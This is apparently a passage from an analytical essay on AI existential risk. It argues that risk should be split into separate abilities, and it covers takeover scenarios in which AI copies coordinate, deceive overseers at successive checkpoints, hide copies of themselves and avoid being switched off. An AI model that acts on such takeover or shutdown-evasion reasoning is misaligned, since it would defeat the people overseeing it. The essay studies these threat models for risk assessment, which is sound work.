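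Grace also points out that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average. This is weaker evidence, because it shows what intelligence is worth to people who mostly respect the law and other people's property, which the AI in a takeover story does not.

Treating power as a separate requirement lowers the risk estimate, but how much depends on how often capable AI systems get access. If an AI has a 50% chance of becoming capable enough and a 20% chance of getting the access it would need, and the two are independent, it has a 10% chance of both. But people give systems access because those systems are capable. A bank is much more likely to let an AI run its payments if the AI has never made a mistake. If capable AI systems nearly always get access, separating power from intelligence barely changes the estimate.

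AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* makes the related objection that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users of AI, whereas the most aggressive ones will set the pace. Its example is Grok, a chatbot that declared itself "MechaHitler". Grok's owner took it down briefly, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions. A hospital that refuses to use an AI doesn't protect anyone from a firm that puts the same AI in charge of its factories.

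Sotala lists reasons owners might deliberately free an AI, including profit, crime, moral conviction, desperation and confidence that it is safe. An AI could also be in charge while officially confined. If it only gives a company advice, but its advice has never been wrong, few managers will risk their jobs by ignoring it. An AI might therefore gain power before it becomes highly intelligent, and an average AI that controls a country's electricity supply could do more harm than a brilliant one that controls nothing.

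Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI won't outperform trained people by a meaningful margin at forecasting geopolitical events, especially teams of people using simple software. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. Narayanan explains that humans do badly at chess because they can't compute enough, but that most tasks have other limits, such as existing knowledge in medical research.

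Neither prediction has clearly failed. The best bots have so far only matched professional forecasters. AI systems can out-argue champion debaters, but nobody has tested whether they can persuade people to make serious sacrifices. If bots become much better than professional forecasters next year, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been wrong about one capability. Their argument about power would still hold, because even an excellent forecaster needs someone to act on its forecasts.

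### Checkpoints that may not be separate

Some critics think humanity would have several chances to stop a dangerous AI, because people would have to build it, let it control the resources it depends on, automate the whole economy, give it access to weapons, and then fail to switch it off. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, attribute versions of this argument to the psychologist Steven Pinker and the AI researcher Blake Richards, among others. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues reject every one of these chances after the first, mainly by appealing to Bostrom's early definition of superintelligence. On that definition, a superintelligent system greatly exceeds humans in virtually all domains, so it must also exceed them at planning and persuasion. It could therefore make money on the markets, hack its way to weapons and hide copies of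 itself before anyone tried to switch it off.

The definition bundles every ability together, so the AI has no single weakness that could make it fail at any step. That may be reasonable for a system that meets the definition, although greater ability can't always make up for a large disadvantage in resources. But the definition leaves out the systems that people might build first. For example, an AI that was brilliant at hacking but mediocre at planning might reach the weapons and then fail to protect itself against being switched off.

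The critics can make the opposite mistake by treating the checkpoints as independent. An AI that can deceive the people at one checkpoint can probably deceive those at the next, and a government that ignores one warning may ignore another. If the same weakness determines whether all five checkpoints fail, having five is no safer than having one.

Swoboda and colleagues are more hopeful about the checkpoint before anyone builds a superintelligence, but they doubt that people would recognise the danger in time or agree to stop. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, but no leading laboratory paused.

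Treating the claims as a bundle may become more accurate as AI improves. *The Problem*, a post on LessWrong, predicts that weak AIs will have a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills, while strong ones will be well outside the human range. The first prediction fits the systems of 2026 well. If the second is right, separating the claims will matter mainly during the transition, so the length of the transition is important. One commenter on *The Problem* argued that if roughly human-level AIs exist for several years first, vastly superhuman AI will arrive in a crucially different world. Defenders would have had years to use the earlier systems to repair software and improve their monitoring, though people who wanted to misuse those systems would have had the same amount of time.

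### Numbers instead of brilliance

Karnofsky's argument in his Cold Takes essay doesn't require any superpower. He estimated in 2022 that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. That would be more than 100 times the size of the United States armed forces, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more hardware and multiply into the billions. He compares them with a huge population of skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

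Amodei gives more recent figures for a similar idea. He expects that the computers used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. A million such copies could do as much thinking as 10 to 100 million people, although he adds that the physical world or slower software might limit their speed.

Karnofsky's argument doesn't assume that a machine will be vastly cleverer than people, but it depends heavily on coordination. He asks readers to assume that the AIs "coordinate with each other to try and overthrow humanity". He then argues that what matters is the total number and resources of the AIs compared with ours. But a population's output also depends on λ, the exponent that determines how output grows with numbers. The table below compares 300 million copies with 5 billion people of the same individual ability. It sets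 λ at 0.8 for the people, which is only a guess, and varies it for the copies.

| λ for the copies | Copies' output as a share of the people's |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.5% |
| 0.8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 74% |
| 1.0 | 520% |

A small advantage in coordination would thus make up for being greatly outnumbered, and a small disadvantage would make the copies almost irrelevant. No one knows λ for populations of this size. When Cursor gave 20 coding agents the same role, their λ was below 0.4, but better-organised teams have done much better. The calculation also leaves out what people already own, such as power stations and armies.

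The copies would also have to keep their plan secret. If 300 million copies each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of warning somebody, people could expect about 300 warnings. Identical copies might keep the secret better, because perhaps none of them would ever warn anyone, but developers could then learn a lot about all of them by testing one thoroughly. The risk in Karnofsky's scenario depends heavily on the copies sharing a goal, so counting them is not enough to estimate it, and an estimate based only on how clever the best model is would leave the scenario out entirely.

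### Thresholds for separate dangers

AI companies already count some of the dangers separately. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks a model's abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each category has a "high" and a "critical" threshold, and a model that reaches either must have stronger safeguards. OpenAI restricted its Astra model in August 2026 because of the model's possible hacking ability, regardless of its average score on other tests. A limit on perplexity would instead restrain general progress without checking for any particular danger.

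OpenAI's categories cover hacking and self-improvement from Bostrom's list, along with the part of technology research that could most easily kill people. They don't cover strategizing or economic productivity. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, also tracked persuasion, but the 2025 version dropped it. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. So companies can agree that separate thresholds are valuable and still disagree about which powers need one.

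Separate thresholds can also miss combinations of abilities. An attacker may get into a company by breaking its software or by fooling an employee. If a model has a 40% chance of succeeding at each, and the two are independent, it has a 64% chance of getting in when it tries both, even though it would pass a separate test for each with a 50% limit. Testing one copy may also give little information about ten thousand copies working together, or about what a customer will connect the model to next year.

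In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) define superintelligence as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks", but most of their advice to governments concerns particular dangers. To stop terrorists from using AI to make pathogens or attack infrastructure, they would track advanced chips, guard the strongest models against theft and train models to refuse harmful requests. For economic strength, they recommend making chips domestically, because they expect a country's power to depend on how many chips it has as well as how good its AI is. They therefore treat the quantity of chips separately from the quality of AI, although their definition mentions only quality.

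The single word causes more trouble in Hendrycks and colleagues' plan for deterrence. They argue that states will sabotage any rival that makes a bid for dominance through AI, and that fear of sabotage can deter them all from trying. This works only if both sides know what counts as such a bid. One government might see an AI that finds flaws in military software as an emergency, while its rival sees it as a useful tool for repairing them. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states explain in advance how they would escalate, and this warning would be much clearer if it named the abilities that would provoke an attack.

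Their list of possible weapons also mixes both kinds of risk. A cyberweapon that destroyed a country's infrastructure might bring a sweeping advantage by itself, and so might a new generation of drones. Escaping nuclear retaliation is harder, because an attacker that found every enemy submarine would still need to find the mobile missile launchers or have a nearly perfect missile defence. An estimate for "superintelligent weapons" in general would probably be too low for the danger of a sweeping advantage and too high for the danger of an attacker escaping retaliation.

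Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that if only one country had superintelligence, it might overwhelm its rivals as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. The Spanish had steel, guns and horses, but the Aztecs still drove them out of Tenochtitlan in 1520. Hernán Cortés took the city the following year with the help of tens of thousands of indigenous allies, after smallpox had killed a large part of its population. His better weapons might not have been enough without the allies and the smallpox.
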